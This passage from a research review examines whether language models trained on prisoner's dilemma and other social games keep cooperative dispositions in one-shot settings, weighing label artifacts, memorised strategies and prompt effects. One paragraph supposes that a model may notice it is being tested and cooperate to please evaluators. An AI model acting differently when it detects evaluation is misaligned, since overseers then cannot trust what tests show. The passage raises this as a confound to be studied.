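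Training rewarded these models for the act of cooperating in each round, not for any repayment it brought from a partner, and would have rewarded it just as much in a one-shot game. Their cooperation is therefore not the misfire that the mismatch hypothesis describes.

It is also unclear how much the models had learned. In training, the cooperative move was called "action1" and the other "action2". Most tests used "action3" and "action4" in the same order, so a habit of choosing the lower number would have looked like a moral disposition. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that it depended partly on the labels. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned a general principle.

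In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a narrow set of examples. One version was trained on examples of a selfish player and the other on examples of a moral player, both in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. In trust games, the moral version invested at a rate of 99 percent and reciprocated at 88 percent. In ultimatum games, both versions always offered an equal split. A selfish proposer who fears rejection might also offer an equal split, so the offers alone don't show whether the selfish training carried over to this game. The moral version learned from examples of kindness rather than from partners who rewarded it.

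Two other studies found that training on games affects behaviour well outside them. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35 percent. The reduction occurred after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on reciprocity games between pairs, the best-known setting for direct reciprocity.

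*You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on a single dilemma, then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade. The prompt told every agent to exploit the others, yet the trained copies behaved very differently from untrained ones with the same prompt. The paper interprets this as a cooperative disposition that transferred from the dilemma. If so, the disposition persisted despite the prompt. But agents in Sugarscape may deal with each other again, so it is not a one-shot game.

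An older experiment did change the length of the game. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) trained simple agents on games that had a 10 percent chance of ending after each step, then tested them on games of exactly ten steps. Nothing in their training had taught the agents to expect a fixed end, so an agent could cooperate at step ten without knowing it was the last step, just as a person might help a stranger without knowing that they will never meet again.

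### Other reasons for a model to cooperate

Models are trained on text about these games, including the famous prisoner's dilemma, so a model may simply repeat the strategy that text recommends, whether tit-for-tat or defection. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, even named the game in their prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. This is a fair point about winning tournaments, but a model can still repeat the lesson that cooperation works in long games and fails in short ones. Correct behaviour in a familiar game is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

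Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the prompt also strongly influences play, and they chose the most consistent of several versions. Affonso randomised the names and order of the options, which removes one source of error, but did not test alternative cover stories on a large scale.

Researchers can also misdescribe what the models knew. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had judged models as if they knew the maximum length of the game. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never gave any limit. The models cooperated around 90 percent of the time right up to round 15. That would have been a striking example of cooperation without a future if they had known the game was ending, but they had good reason to expect another round.

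Developers train assistants to be helpful, which might make them cooperate with anyone, but the evidence is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' donation games, models that had only learned to predict text cooperated about 54 percent of the time over 200 rounds. Those trained on example answers cooperated about 14 percent of the time, and those with further training about 10 percent. The 54 percent may not reflect kindness, because it hardly changed when the benefit of a donation fell by more than half, as one would expect if the models were choosing almost at random. Still, the training did not make the models cooperate with everyone.

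A model may also detect that it is being tested. A prompt with neutral labels, points and a payoff table looks like an experiment, and the model gains nothing from the points. It might cooperate because its training rewarded answers that evaluators liked, much as people in laboratory dictator games may give because a researcher is watching. Researchers can't distinguish this from a disposition to help the partner using cooperation rates alone. They could embed the same choice in an ordinary task, such as sharing computing time with another agent, and see whether the model still cooperates.

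None of these studies isolates a misfire. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) meets some of the requirements, since it varies both anonymity and whether agents know when a public goods game will end, but it prompts existing models instead of training new ones. A direct test could follow the design of *Habits of Virtue*. Researchers would train one copy of a model on long prisoner's dilemmas and another on short ones, rewarding each copy for its own total score over the whole match. Both copies would then play a single round with an anonymous partner, with new labels and a new story. Researchers would also have to check that both copies could correctly report that no other round would follow. If the copy trained on long games still cooperated more, its disposition to cooperate would have persisted in a game where cooperating no longer raised its score.
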